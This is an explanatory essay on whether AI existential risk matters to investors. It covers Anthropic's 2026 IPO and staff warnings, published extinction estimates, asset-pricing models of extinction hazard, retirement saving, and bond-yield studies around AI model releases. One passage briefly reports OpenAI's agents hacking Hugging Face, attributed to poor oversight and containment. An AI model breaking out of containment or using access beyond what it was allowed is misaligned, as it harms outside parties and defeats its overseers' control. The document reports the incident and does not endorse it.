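# Is Existential Risk from AI a Material Investment Risk or a Reputational and ESG Concern?

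## What is being judged, and what an investor needs to know first

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI causes human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Whether it is also an investment risk became a practical question in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and some of its researchers were saying openly that AI could kill everyone. Anthropic is one of the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, which also include OpenAI and Google.

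The argument began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent about three years training AI models, mostly at OpenAI, and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their makers intend, replied overnight that Coxon was right: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Hubinger's personal estimate of the chance was more than 10% within the next decade, and he added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) reported that a colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote in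 a personal capacity that concern increased with employees' seniority. Most headlines left out that Hubinger considers today's models low risk and fears later systems that can improve themselves, a caveat included in State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026).

Bankers were then discussing a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, with a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors. On 18 November it priced the shares at $83, which was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to ABC 10 News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Trading began the next day. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026) described the offering as the biggest public stock offering ever. Investors bought after the warning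 was published, but the sale alone can't show whether they disbelieved it, or believed it and saw nothing a shareholder could do about it.

### The vocabulary

For investors, the most important distinction is between extinction and a lesser AI catastrophe. A lesser catastrophe is a very large AI-caused harm that leaves people, markets and courts in existence, such as a cyberattack that cuts a country's power for weeks or an engineered disease that kills a million people. Afterwards, people still own shares, file lawsuits and pass laws, whereas extinction would leave no shareholders. Existential risk also includes an intermediate case in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, and nobody knows what shares would be worth then.

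Under US securities law, information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. European reporting rules use double materiality, which requires a company to disclose both what affects its finances and how it affects the world. An AI developer's contribution to extinction risk easily counts as an effect on the world, but whether it also counts as something that affects the company's finances is disputed.

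Fiduciary duty is the legal duty of people who manage other people's money to act with care and loyalty towards them. It binds pension trustees, for example, so they can't simply follow a private conviction about AI in either direction.

ESG stands for environmental, social and governance factors in choosing or overseeing investments. Investors may consider these factors for financial or ethical reasons. An analyst who lowers a coal company's valuation because carbon taxes will reduce its profits is doing ESG, and so is a church fund that refuses on principle to invest in tobacco. Calling AI risk "an ESG concern" therefore leaves open whether it is a financial risk.

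A tail risk is a very large loss that is thought unlikely. Investors usually handle tail risks by holding something that pays out in the bad case, but this doesn't work for extinction because nobody would be left to pay or collect. Extinction also may not be unlikely enough to count as a tail risk. It would count at a probability of one in ten thousand, but hardly at Hubinger's estimate of one in ten or more within a decade.

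### Four claims

People arguing about whether AI risk is "financial" tend to conflate four propositions. An investor can accept any one of them and reject the rest.

One is that the chance of extinction should change what a portfolio holds. A high probability isn't enough to make this true. Extinction would leave cash, government bonds, gold and Anthropic shares equally worthless, so the risk can favour one holding over another only through what happens beforehand, for instance if rising fear moves some prices more than others. It might also change how much a person should save at all. A columnist put the saver's version in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), asking whether to bother with a pension. (Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, which matters if retirement is near.)

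A separate claim is that lesser catastrophes, and the response to them, threaten company earnings. This is true if AI-caused harm can leave a company with a bill that is large relative to its profits. An investor can accept this without believing that AI will cause extinction. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Yet he blamed the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on bad oversight and "horribly designed" containment. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the incident the responsibility of OpenAI's management, which suggests liability. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated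 such incidents, and a pause costs money.

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reproduces figures from researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, whose expert panel estimated a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 if development continues as it is. Catastrophic harm meant on the order of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Hurricanes have caused losses that large, so the estimate is no guide to the risk of extinction, but an insurer or a bondholder would want to know it.

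Some investors want to help reduce the risk through stewardship, which means meeting with management, voting and applying public pressure. This is justified only if investors can shift the odds at a cost that their clients have good reason to bear. The case for stewardship is, if anything, stronger when investors can't find a better portfolio, since a universal owner, a fund so large and diversified that its returns depend mostly on the whole economy, has nowhere to move its money. But it is hard to know what to ask for. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said "We need to slow down" in an interview that month (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). Coxon complained that Anthropic's staff understand the danger and are "locked in a race to get there first". If that is right, persuading one company would not be enough, because that company already agrees, and investors would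 have to influence its rivals or the government.

Some also suspect that talk of the risk is ethics, branding or an ESG label. This is a claim about the speakers, and it would be true if they talked about the risk because it made them money or looked good, or if a fund adopted the words without changing what it did. Axios reported that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that suits incumbents. Sceptics disagree about whether the warnings work as marketing. LeCun called them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that at least some of the companies believe what they say, but argues that a decade of doom talk has made them richer. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he writes that venture capitalists "toss in billions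 more" with every alarm.

The evidence mostly suggests that the September episode was not a stunt. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. *State of AI* adds that no underwriter wants a client's alignment lead to announce that there is no plan weeks before the share sale begins. The same article grants that a reputation for candour about danger has been good for Anthropic's business. Both points can be true, and neither bears much on whether the danger is real, since a company can also profit from fear of a real danger.

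Critics cited in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raise the opposite ethical objection, that speculative scenarios draw attention from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Those are standard ESG topics, so an ESG investor might decide to spend less time on extinction risk.

### The probabilities, and what they are probabilities of

People in the field use p(doom) to mean their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

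Sources differ on what Amodei's much-repeated figure of 10 to 25% measures. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, gives it as the probability that AI destroys humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him as giving it for the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could still leave several billion survivors. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that in 2025 he gave a figure of 25% for an even vaguer outcome, things going "really, really badly".

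At the low end, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists LeCun's estimate as below 0.01%. Marcus rejects the prediction of extinction by 2030 but does not dismiss AI's other dangers. He objects that nobody has carefully explained how a motive plus superintelligence would lead to the death of every human. The psychologist Steven Pinker has been a sceptic in print since 2018, and his *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) argues against the blogger Scott Alexander, whose estimate is among the higher ones below.

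| Who | What the number refers to | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | p(doom) | 99.99% | Scribner |
| Scott Alexander | AI extinguishes humanity | one in five to one in three | Pinker |
| Elon Musk, head of the AI developer xAI | p(doom) | around 20% | Scribner |
| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner (2023) | it "turns out catastrophic" | 20% | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* |
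| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate (August 2026) | AI causes human extinction | 10–20% | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger (September 2026) | AI kills all humans within a decade | above 10% | Axios |
| Yann LeCun | p(doom) | below 0.01% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |

As the press reported the estimates, only Hubinger's has a time frame, and an investor can do very little with a probability that lacks one.

Surveys cover more than the famous names but have the same problem. In 2023 a team led by Katja Grace asked AI researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question sets no time limit and combines two outcomes. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle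 90% running from 0% to 70%. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers, so people can quote either a frightening or a calming figure from the same data.

The answers seem to depend on how the question is worded and who is asked. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical answer was 5% for the general question and 10% for a question specifically about losing control of advanced AI, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI could end in disaster. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% when organisers put a version of the 2023 question to the audience of a public event at Harvard. Those people had chosen to spend an evening hearing about AI risk, so their answers don't represent the views of any wider group.

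Forecasting exercises estimate the risk by a set date. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one that brought together 22 people. Some were domain experts worried about AI, and the others were sceptics, mainly "superforecasters", who have strong records of predicting ordinary events. The worried experts gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, more than 160 times the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%.

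Investors need a yearly rate for valuation, and they can calculate one from a probability that has a date attached. If a total probability P is spread evenly over n years, the rate is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). Hubinger's figure comes to at least 1% a year. Over roughly 75 years, the worried experts' figure comes to about 0.3% a year and the sceptics' to less than 0.002%. Spreading the risk evenly is a simplification that few of these people would accept, least of all Hubinger, who worries about systems that don't exist yet.

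All of these numbers are judgements. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from counts of houses and fires, but there could never be a useful count for extinction by AI, because anybody who checks the record will find zero past extinctions whatever the true danger was. Hinton said of estimates like his own, "Anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess." Asking a chatbot doesn't solve the problem. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 AI models and got a median of 10%, with far less spread than among the researchers, but thinks the answers probably reflect published polls and other training text.

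A judgement can still be well or badly informed, and some will be tested. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that in the most aggressive scenarios things could be out of control by the end of 2027, which anyone can check then. A trustee shouldn't rely on how alarming the number feels. In *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, Wiggins (2026), who writes about investors' behaviour, imagines a cheap new form of nuclear power with a 10% chance of killing all human life over 50 years. He thinks most of us would hold off. He also thinks the same odds for AI leave many people calm because AI seems benign and the danger abstract, and that a long power cut or a serious data breach might change that quickly. Investors would then be reacting to a lesser catastrophe, even though the odds of extinction might not have changed.

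## Working out what human extinction would do to the value of a portfolio

A 10% chance of extinction over ten years, spread evenly, comes to about 1.05% a year. This yearly figure is the extinction hazard, the probability that humanity ends during a given year if it has survived until then. To price a share using this hazard, an investor has to decide what a dividend is worth if nobody is alive to receive it.

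### A payoff that nobody collects

The price of anything that pays out later is an average over the ways the future might go. Investors weight each future by how likely it is, and again by how much they would value one more dollar in it. That second weight is the stochastic discount factor. It is high for a depression, when people are short of money, and low for a boom. In symbols,

price today = E[M × Y]

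where Y is the payoff, M is the stochastic discount factor and E means the average over all possible futures.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) apply this equation to AI. They reason that M should be zero after extinction, however well the asset itself holds up, because people alive today don't value payouts that no human will receive. Finance theory normally rules out a weight of zero because it would let somebody buy a possible payoff for free, but a security that pays only after extinction should have a price of zero.

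M would also be zero if AI made everyone so rich that an extra dollar brought them nothing. Andrews and Farboodi therefore use a single date, after which it no longer matters what anybody owns, to represent either extinction or extreme wealth. The date could also represent a permanent loss of human control, if the AI systems in charge ignored property rights. If they respected those rights, M would be positive, but nobody knows how to estimate it.

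Since the futures with extinction add nothing to the average, the price is a product of two things:

price today = (chance that humanity survives to the payment date) × E[M × Y, given survival]

Suppose a safe bond that pays $100 next year would sell for $97 if there were no risk of extinction. With a 1% chance of extinction before it pays, it would sell for 99% of that, or $96.03.

### Why doom and boom both raise interest rates

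A buyer who pays $97 for that bond earns 3.1%, and a buyer who pays $96.03 earns 4.1%. Each percentage point of extinction risk adds about one percentage point to the interest rate.

The full rule comes from asking what M is in the futures where people survive. A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today for two reasons. People are impatient, and they usually expect to be richer, which makes one more dollar less useful to them. If consumption grows at a rate g, the standard assumption is that the value of an extra dollar shrinks by a factor of (1 + g)^(−γ). The number γ is called risk aversion. When it is 1, a person who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much, and a higher γ makes the value drop faster. Writing β for the discount due to impatience and h for the hazard, a safe bond that pays one unit next year costs

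β × (1 − h) × (1 + g)^(−γ)

and for small numbers the interest rate on it is approximately

real interest rate = impatience + γ × growth + extinction hazard

The rate is "real" because it leaves inflation out.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) bases its argument on this rule. People have little reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer later, or if they expect it to kill them. In both cases fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, so the real interest rate rises. A high rate therefore wouldn't show which of the two futures investors expected.

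Expected growth and fear of extinction both raise real interest rates, but by very different amounts. With γ at 1 and impatience at 1% a year, Chow and colleagues calculate that 1% growth gives a real rate of 2%, and that an AI-driven boom with 30% growth would give 31%. Hubinger's minimum estimate of the danger would add only about one percentage point. Fear of extinction would raise rates as much as the boom only if investors expected a roughly one in four chance of extinction every year.

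Growth doesn't always raise rates. If AI makes the future less certain as well as richer, people may save more as a precaution, which pushes rates down. Growth also has little effect if people care only about being richer than their neighbours, or if new products keep an extra dollar as useful as ever. Maresca (2026), in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, gets falling rates from a model in which people differ in what they own. Chow and colleagues point out that extinction risk would still raise rates in the cases of neighbours and new products, because savings are useless to the dead, whatever their tastes were. Fear of a lesser catastrophe can instead raise the price of safe bonds and lower their yields, because the survivors would be poor and would badly want money.

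Individuals seem to save less when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues cite research from Malawi, where people saved more and invested more in education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which often kills by about 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The evidence on threats to everyone is much weaker. In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish mention a few papers finding that people who feared nuclear war saved less, but their 2023 paper describes American surveys from the Cold War in which greater fear was associated with more saving. Even a clear result on nuclear war would be limited evidence about extinction, since most people expect a nuclear war to leave survivors.

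### What one point of hazard does to a share

A simple way to value a share is to divide next year's dividend by the gap between the return that investors require and the rate at which dividends grow:

price = dividend ÷ (required return − dividend growth)

If investors require a return of 6% and dividends grow at 2%, the gap is 4 percentage points and the share is worth 25 times its dividend. With an added extinction risk of 1% a year, investors need 7% in the years they survive to make up for the chance of losing everything. The gap becomes 5 points and the share is worth 20 times its dividend, a fall of 20%.

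An extinction risk of 1% a year lowers the price of a share by a fifth because much of the share's value lies in dividends that are decades away. The later a payment is due, the more likely extinction is to prevent it. A payment due in one year loses about 1% of its value, one due in ten years loses about 10%, and one due in thirty years loses about 26%.

Shares in fast-growing companies lose more for the same reason. If dividends grow at 4% instead of 2%, the share price falls by a third, from 50 times the dividend to about 33. If dividends don't grow at all, the price falls by about 14%.

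The estimates from the previous section give very different values for the first share. The worried experts' estimate of 20% by 2100, or about 0.3% a year, would lower the price from 25 to about 23. The sceptical forecasters' estimate would lower the price by less than 0.1%, which an analyst could safely ignore.

All of this assumes that the hazard stays constant forever, which few of the people who worry about AI expect. If the hazard were instead 1.05% a year for ten years and then disappeared, perhaps because researchers had learned how to control advanced AI, the share would be worth just under 23 times its dividend, a fall of about 8.5%. An investor therefore needs to estimate both how large the hazard is and how long it will last.

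These calculations also leave out the growth that AI could bring if it goes well. Faster growth should raise dividends, but by the interest-rate rule it also raises the rate at which investors discount them. One extra percentage point of growth adds one point to dividend growth and γ points to the discount rate, so good news about growth lowers the price of the average share if γ is above 1 and raises it if γ is below 1. (Chow and colleagues' 2023 draft reverses this condition in one sentence, though the example that follows is right.) Economists disagree about the size of γ, so the theory implies that interest rates would rise but not which way the stock market as a whole would move. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, the 2026 version of the paper also finds a large effect on interest rates and an ambiguous one on the extra return that shares earn over safe bonds.

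### Why the risk gives no reason to prefer one share to another

Take two assets that pay on the same date. By the product rule above, the price of each is the chance of survival multiplied by what the payoff would be worth if people survive. Divide one price by the other and the chance of survival cancels:

price of A ÷ price of B = E[M × Y of A, given survival] ÷ E[M × Y of B, given survival]

A chance of human extinction lowers the value of all claims on profits in a given year by the same proportion, so it gives investors no reason to prefer one of those claims to another. If humanity were certain to survive, a claim on an AI developer's profits in 2036 might be worth $60 today, and a similar claim on a water company $40. A 10% chance of extinction before then reduces these values to $54 and $36, and a 50% chance reduces them to $30 and $20. The AI claim is worth one and a half times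 as much as the other in every case.

The result applies even to the company that might cause the extinction. If a fund sells its Anthropic shares because Anthropic could kill everyone, and buys shares in the water company instead, it has done nothing to protect its members' wealth. There may be other good reasons to sell, but the chance that every asset becomes worthless at once isn't one. It also isn't a reason to swap shares for bonds that pay out over the same period, since, as Chow and colleagues put it, extinction would make the return on both −100%.

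Extinction would cancel a pension fund's liabilities as well as its assets. If the fund owes a member $1,000 in 2046 and holds a bond that pays $1,000 in 2046, the two stay matched however likely extinction is. The trustees will need the full $1,000 if the member is alive to claim it, so they can't use the risk of extinction as a reason to set aside less.

Some practitioners take a similar view of nuclear war. Daily Maverick describes a note by Peter Berezin, chief global strategist at BCA Research, who put the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear conflict in the coming year at 10% and still advised investors to "stay bullish on stocks". He reasoned that shares might fall to zero in a nuclear war, but so would everything else. That is a sound reason to leave extinction out of the comparison, but it isn't enough to justify buying shares. Shares still have to look better than bonds in the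 other possible futures, including limited nuclear wars in which governments keep paying their debts while many companies fail.

For AI, too, choosing between shares gets difficult in the futures where humanity survives. News that a developer has lost control of a model might raise the odds of extinction, but it would also raise the odds of lawsuits, new regulation or a lesser catastrophe, which would hurt some companies much more than others. An investor could be right to sell the developer's shares for that reason, without extinction risk playing any part in the decision.

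The timing of payoffs also matters, because humanity is more likely to survive to 2027 than to 2057. An investor who thinks extinction is more likely than market prices imply should find near payoffs cheap and distant ones expensive. On this ground alone, a company that pays out most of its profits now looks better than one that promises enormous profits in thirty years. However, the investor gains only by spending the early money, since reinvesting each dividend in another thirty-year project leaves them as exposed as before.

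An investor could also try to profit from other people's fear. Chow and colleagues suggest in the forum post that anyone who thinks the market is underestimating AI could bet on rising real rates. If other investors come to agree, long-term bonds fall in price and the bet pays. This works only if they come to agree while there is still time to spend the winnings, so the bet is worth nothing if extinction comes as a surprise.

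### AI shares as insurance against AI

One financial argument for owning AI shares is that they can insure people against losing their income to AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) sets out a model of this. Chen is an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, but the paper doesn't represent the Board's views. A singularity here is a sudden, dramatic improvement in AI. In the model, each singularity makes the economy 50% larger but halves the typical household's share of it, because the gains go to the owners of private AI companies. The household is left with 75% of what it used to consume.

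AI shares do well after the singularity, when the household is poorer. They go from paying 15% of all dividends to paying 32%, and because total dividends also grow, the amount they pay more than triples. Dividends on other shares rise by only a fifth. The household values an extra dollar more when it is poorer, and with γ at 4, Chen's choice, a dollar after the singularity is worth about three times as much as a dollar before it. An asset that pays the most when money is most useful is worth paying extra for, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back.

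Chen's results, as prices divided by dividends, include these:

| Chance of a singularity per year | Portion of singularities that cause extinction | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | none | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.8% | none | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 |
| 1% | none | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

At a 1% chance of a singularity each year, AI shares cost twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares. If a fifth of singularities cause extinction, the ratio drops to 1.7. It drops because Chen holds the total chance of a singularity fixed, so each extinction replaces a singularity that people would have survived, and AI shares are useful as insurance only if people survive. This is consistent with the rule that extinction risk doesn't affect relative prices. The chance of a survivable singularity falls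 to 0.8%, and the table shows the same ratio of 1.7 for a 0.8% chance of a singularity with no extinction risk. The added 0.2% annual risk of extinction has little effect beyond lowering both prices by 2 or 3%.

These figures depend on the household being unable to buy the private companies that take most of the gains. If it could, it could insure itself properly, and most of the premium on listed AI shares would disappear. Anthropic's flotation has made some of that equity available, but nobody can buy shares in a company that doesn't exist yet. AI shares might also fail to pay out as insurance. Chow and colleagues note that a government might nationalise a company with truly transformative AI, that a developer might have promised to give away profits above some limit, or that the winning company might not be listed on any stock exchange.

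Chen states in a preface that AI agents wrote the rest of the paper, apart from a mostly human-written appendix about the process. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude and worked from Chen's outline and a set of tests, and Chen corrected a few errors by hand. Chen adds that the third proposition is incorrect as written. It holds that a household that can't insure itself may want to block AI development even when society as a whole would gain, which Chen says is true only if extinction risk is left out. The prices in the table don't depend on that proposition, and readers can reproduce the column for other shares with a calculator and the paper's formula. Chen also concedes that the agents should have treated consumption after extinction as undefined instead of zero. At zero consumption, the model's household would value an extra dollar infinitely, when a dollar after extinction should get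 zero weight.

### Whether to stop saving for retirement

A household can spend its money now, which a fund mostly can't do. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, has made a version of this choice. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he still has a retirement account from a job at Google but stopped paying into it about ten years ago. Asked whether the chance that humans won't be around in ten years is above 50%, Soares said it now looks that way.

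If that estimate is right, it makes sense to save less, but saving nothing is harder to justify. A sensible saver weighs the value of a dollar today against the value of a dollar in retirement times the chance that humanity survives until then. Under the same assumptions as before, a survival chance of s multiplies the ratio of planned retirement spending to spending today by s^(1/γ). With even odds of survival, that ratio should be about 71% of what it would otherwise be if γ is 2, and 84% if γ is 4. The cut is less than 50% because reaching old age with no money would be terrible, and a careful person insures against terrible outcomes even when they probably won't happen.

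Soares's odds get worse over a longer horizon, because a 50% chance of extinction per decade leaves a one in eight chance of surviving thirty years. Even so, the formula gives a target of 35% of normal retirement spending if γ is 2 and 60% if it is 4. The target gets close to zero only if survival is almost impossible. But a person can stop contributing before then if they already have enough to cover the lower target. Someone with a large retirement account and a state pension might reasonably stop, while someone with neither might still need to save regularly at the same probabilities.

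Employer matching also changes the calculation. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement Because He's Afraid*, points out that workers who stop contributing give up their employer's matching payments, and that the average retiree's Social Security check is only $2,095. If an employer adds a dollar for each dollar the worker contributes, the money doubles immediately, which offsets a 50% chance of never getting to use it.

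If everyone feared extinction equally and the interest-rate rule held, savers would already earn a higher rate that made up for the danger. The argument for saving less therefore applies only to people who think extinction is more likely than market prices imply. Expecting extinction also affects saving differently from expecting an early death. A parent who expects to die young may save more for the children, but that reason disappears if the children would die too.

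People who skip retirement accounts often cite the prospect of an AI boom as well as extinction. *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024) describes those who expect AI either to make everyone so well off that they won't need the money or to kill them all. It argues that the chance of wanting money in old age is still large enough to plan for, and that American savers have several ways to withdraw the money before retirement. So the relevant probability for a saver is that of a future in which money still matters, which can be much smaller than the chance of survival.

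Within those futures, AI may be a reason to save more. If it takes away someone's wages but leaves shops, rent and property as they are, savings could be all that person has to live on. Chen's households are insuring against this. A contributor to the forum discussion *how much money should we be saving for retirement* notes that some people recommend saving more than usual because they think the stock market hasn't yet priced in what AI will do. They might be wrong about the market, but their advice shows that people who expect powerful AI soon don't all draw Soares's conclusion.

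Saving too little is also a much worse mistake than saving too much. A person who spends everything and survives may be poor for thirty years, while a person who saves and then dies with everyone else has missed some holidays. One commenter on *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* (Annapurna, 2026) wrote that somebody who sees an 80% chance of being dead in two years "still need[s] a plan for the other 20%". By the formula above, that person should still aim for between 45% and 67% of normal retirement spending.

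## Checking whether market prices reflect the risk

To judge whether market prices understate the risk of extinction, a saver first has to work out what risk those prices imply. Government bonds are the best place to look. A share price moves whenever investors revise their expectations of a company's profits, but an ordinary US Treasury bond pays fixed sums on fixed dates, so its price depends mostly on how much people value money on those dates. If investors became more afraid of extinction, the interest-rate rule predicts that bond prices would fall and yields (the returns from holding bonds until repayment) would rise.

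### Bond yields around the release of new models

Andrews and Farboodi looked for this pattern around the release of new AI models. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major update to its main model, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025. They followed yields on ordinary Treasuries and on TIPS, which are Treasuries whose payments rise with inflation. TIPS yields are therefore real interest rates.

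Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after an AI model's release. The fall typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Outside testers sometimes get a model early, which could explain this timing, but in the only case with a stated lead time they had it for just seven days. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, by the large bond manager PIMCO, also reports a fall in yields around big releases since 2023.

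Plenty of other news moved bonds in those years. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before OpenAI released GPT-4. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the result. They picked random trading days as pretend release dates, with as many in each year as there were real releases, and repeated this 5,000 times. If very few of the pretend sets show a change in yields as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation.

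The permutation test assumes that release dates are roughly random within a year, which may be wrong if one company's release prompts another's. A time-shift test avoids that assumption by keeping the real release dates and shifting the bond data backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days, to see whether the fall is just as large when the dates and data are misaligned. Because this test needs bond data from long after each release, it leaves out every release after 7 July 2025.

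Andrews and Farboodi also separated good news about AI progress from bad, using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. They counted a release as good news if the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around that release, and as bad news if it moved later. "Good" means only that progress looked faster, which someone worried about extinction might consider bad. The table gives p-values, the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if releases had no effect on yields. The p-values account for the number of different bonds in each test, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as significant.

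| Releases | Period around each release | Permutation test | Time-shift test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | three weeks either side | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All 30 | six weeks either side | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 with good news | three weeks either side | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| 17 with good news | six weeks either side | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 with bad news | three weeks either side | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| 13 with bad news | six weeks either side | 0.744 | 1.000 |

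Yields fell around good-news releases, and on both tests chance is an unlikely explanation for the fall over the shorter period. The evidence that the fall lasts is weaker. Leaving out any one release makes little difference. Leaving out certain combinations of two or three still shows a fall, but it is no longer statistically significant. Neither the S&P 500 nor shares in Nvidia, which makes AI chips, moved in a clear direction around either kind of release.

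### What a fall in yields could mean

Under the interest-rate rule, lower yields mean that investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or an abundance so great that money stops mattering. Andrews and Farboodi use interest rates for the period from 10 to 20 years ahead to calculate how far either belief would have to move to explain the fall in yields. If γ is 2, the average release would have to lower expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, lower the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points, or do some of each.

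The direction of the change in yields matters more than its size. If new models had made investors more afraid of extinction, and nothing else had changed, yields should have risen. They fell, most clearly around the releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner. So the study doesn't support the idea that bond investors are becoming more worried about extinction.

The estimated falls in the yearly probability are too large to believe easily anyway. Over 30 releases, they add up to 2.93 percentage points. Unless the probability rose again between releases, investors must have started with a yearly probability of at least 2.93%, or about a one in four chance over a decade. That is nearly three times the rate implied by Hubinger's minimum estimate. Andrews and Farboodi accept that the figures may seem surprisingly large and call some of the model's assumptions implausible.

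They also compared ordinary Treasuries with TIPS that pay out on the same date, since extinction risk cancels out of the ratio of their prices. The ratio rose for longer bonds, so at least part of the fall in yields had another cause, perhaps lower expected inflation.

Economists have proposed several causes of falling yields that have nothing to do with extinction. Maresca suggests that AI may enrich shareholders while the people who buy safe bonds expect their wages to lose value, which gives the bond buyers more reason to save and makes them accept lower yields. In *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, this pushes the safe interest rate to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. A year earlier, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) found that rates would rise instead, as households compete to build up wealth before AI arrives. The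 later paper, as quoted in a Blockworks newsletter, describes the pair as bracketing "the range of theoretical possibilities". Because the theory allows for both results, an investor can't infer much from a particular fall in yields.

Ricardo Caballero instead describes a savings glut, in which wealthy households receive most of the gains from an AI boom and save a larger share of them than other households would, lowering interest rates. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this idea, because the cost of insuring against a US government default showed no clear pattern around releases.

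Effects like these could also hide a rise in fear of extinction. If unequal gains lowered yields by 0.2 percentage points while that fear raised them by 0.1, yields would still fall by 0.1.

None of these accounts explains why yields fell on good news but didn't rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi think the bad news may not have been very bad. On Metaculus, the forecast probability that human-level AI will exist before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 points even around the "bad" releases, compared with 1.3 points around the good ones.

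*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. It adds many more open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so that they make up 23 of the 47 models in the enlarged sample. Long-term Treasury yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around the closed releases and rose by about as much around the open ones, so the net effect was close to zero. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between good-news and bad-news releases, which conflicts with the split in the table.

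The rise in yields around open releases could reflect fear, since some people who worry about extinction consider open-weight models especially dangerous because users can remove their safeguards. It could also have an economic explanation, since open models are cheaper and could spread the benefits of AI more widely, and companies may borrow to run their own. Björkegren is more confident that yields move differently around open and closed releases than that they rise around open ones.

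Andrews and Farboodi conclude only that investors take the possibility of large economic effects seriously. Readers can easily draw a stronger conclusion. For example, the blog Marginal Revolution posted the abstract of the 2025 version and answered the question in the paper's title with "No".

### The level of real interest rates

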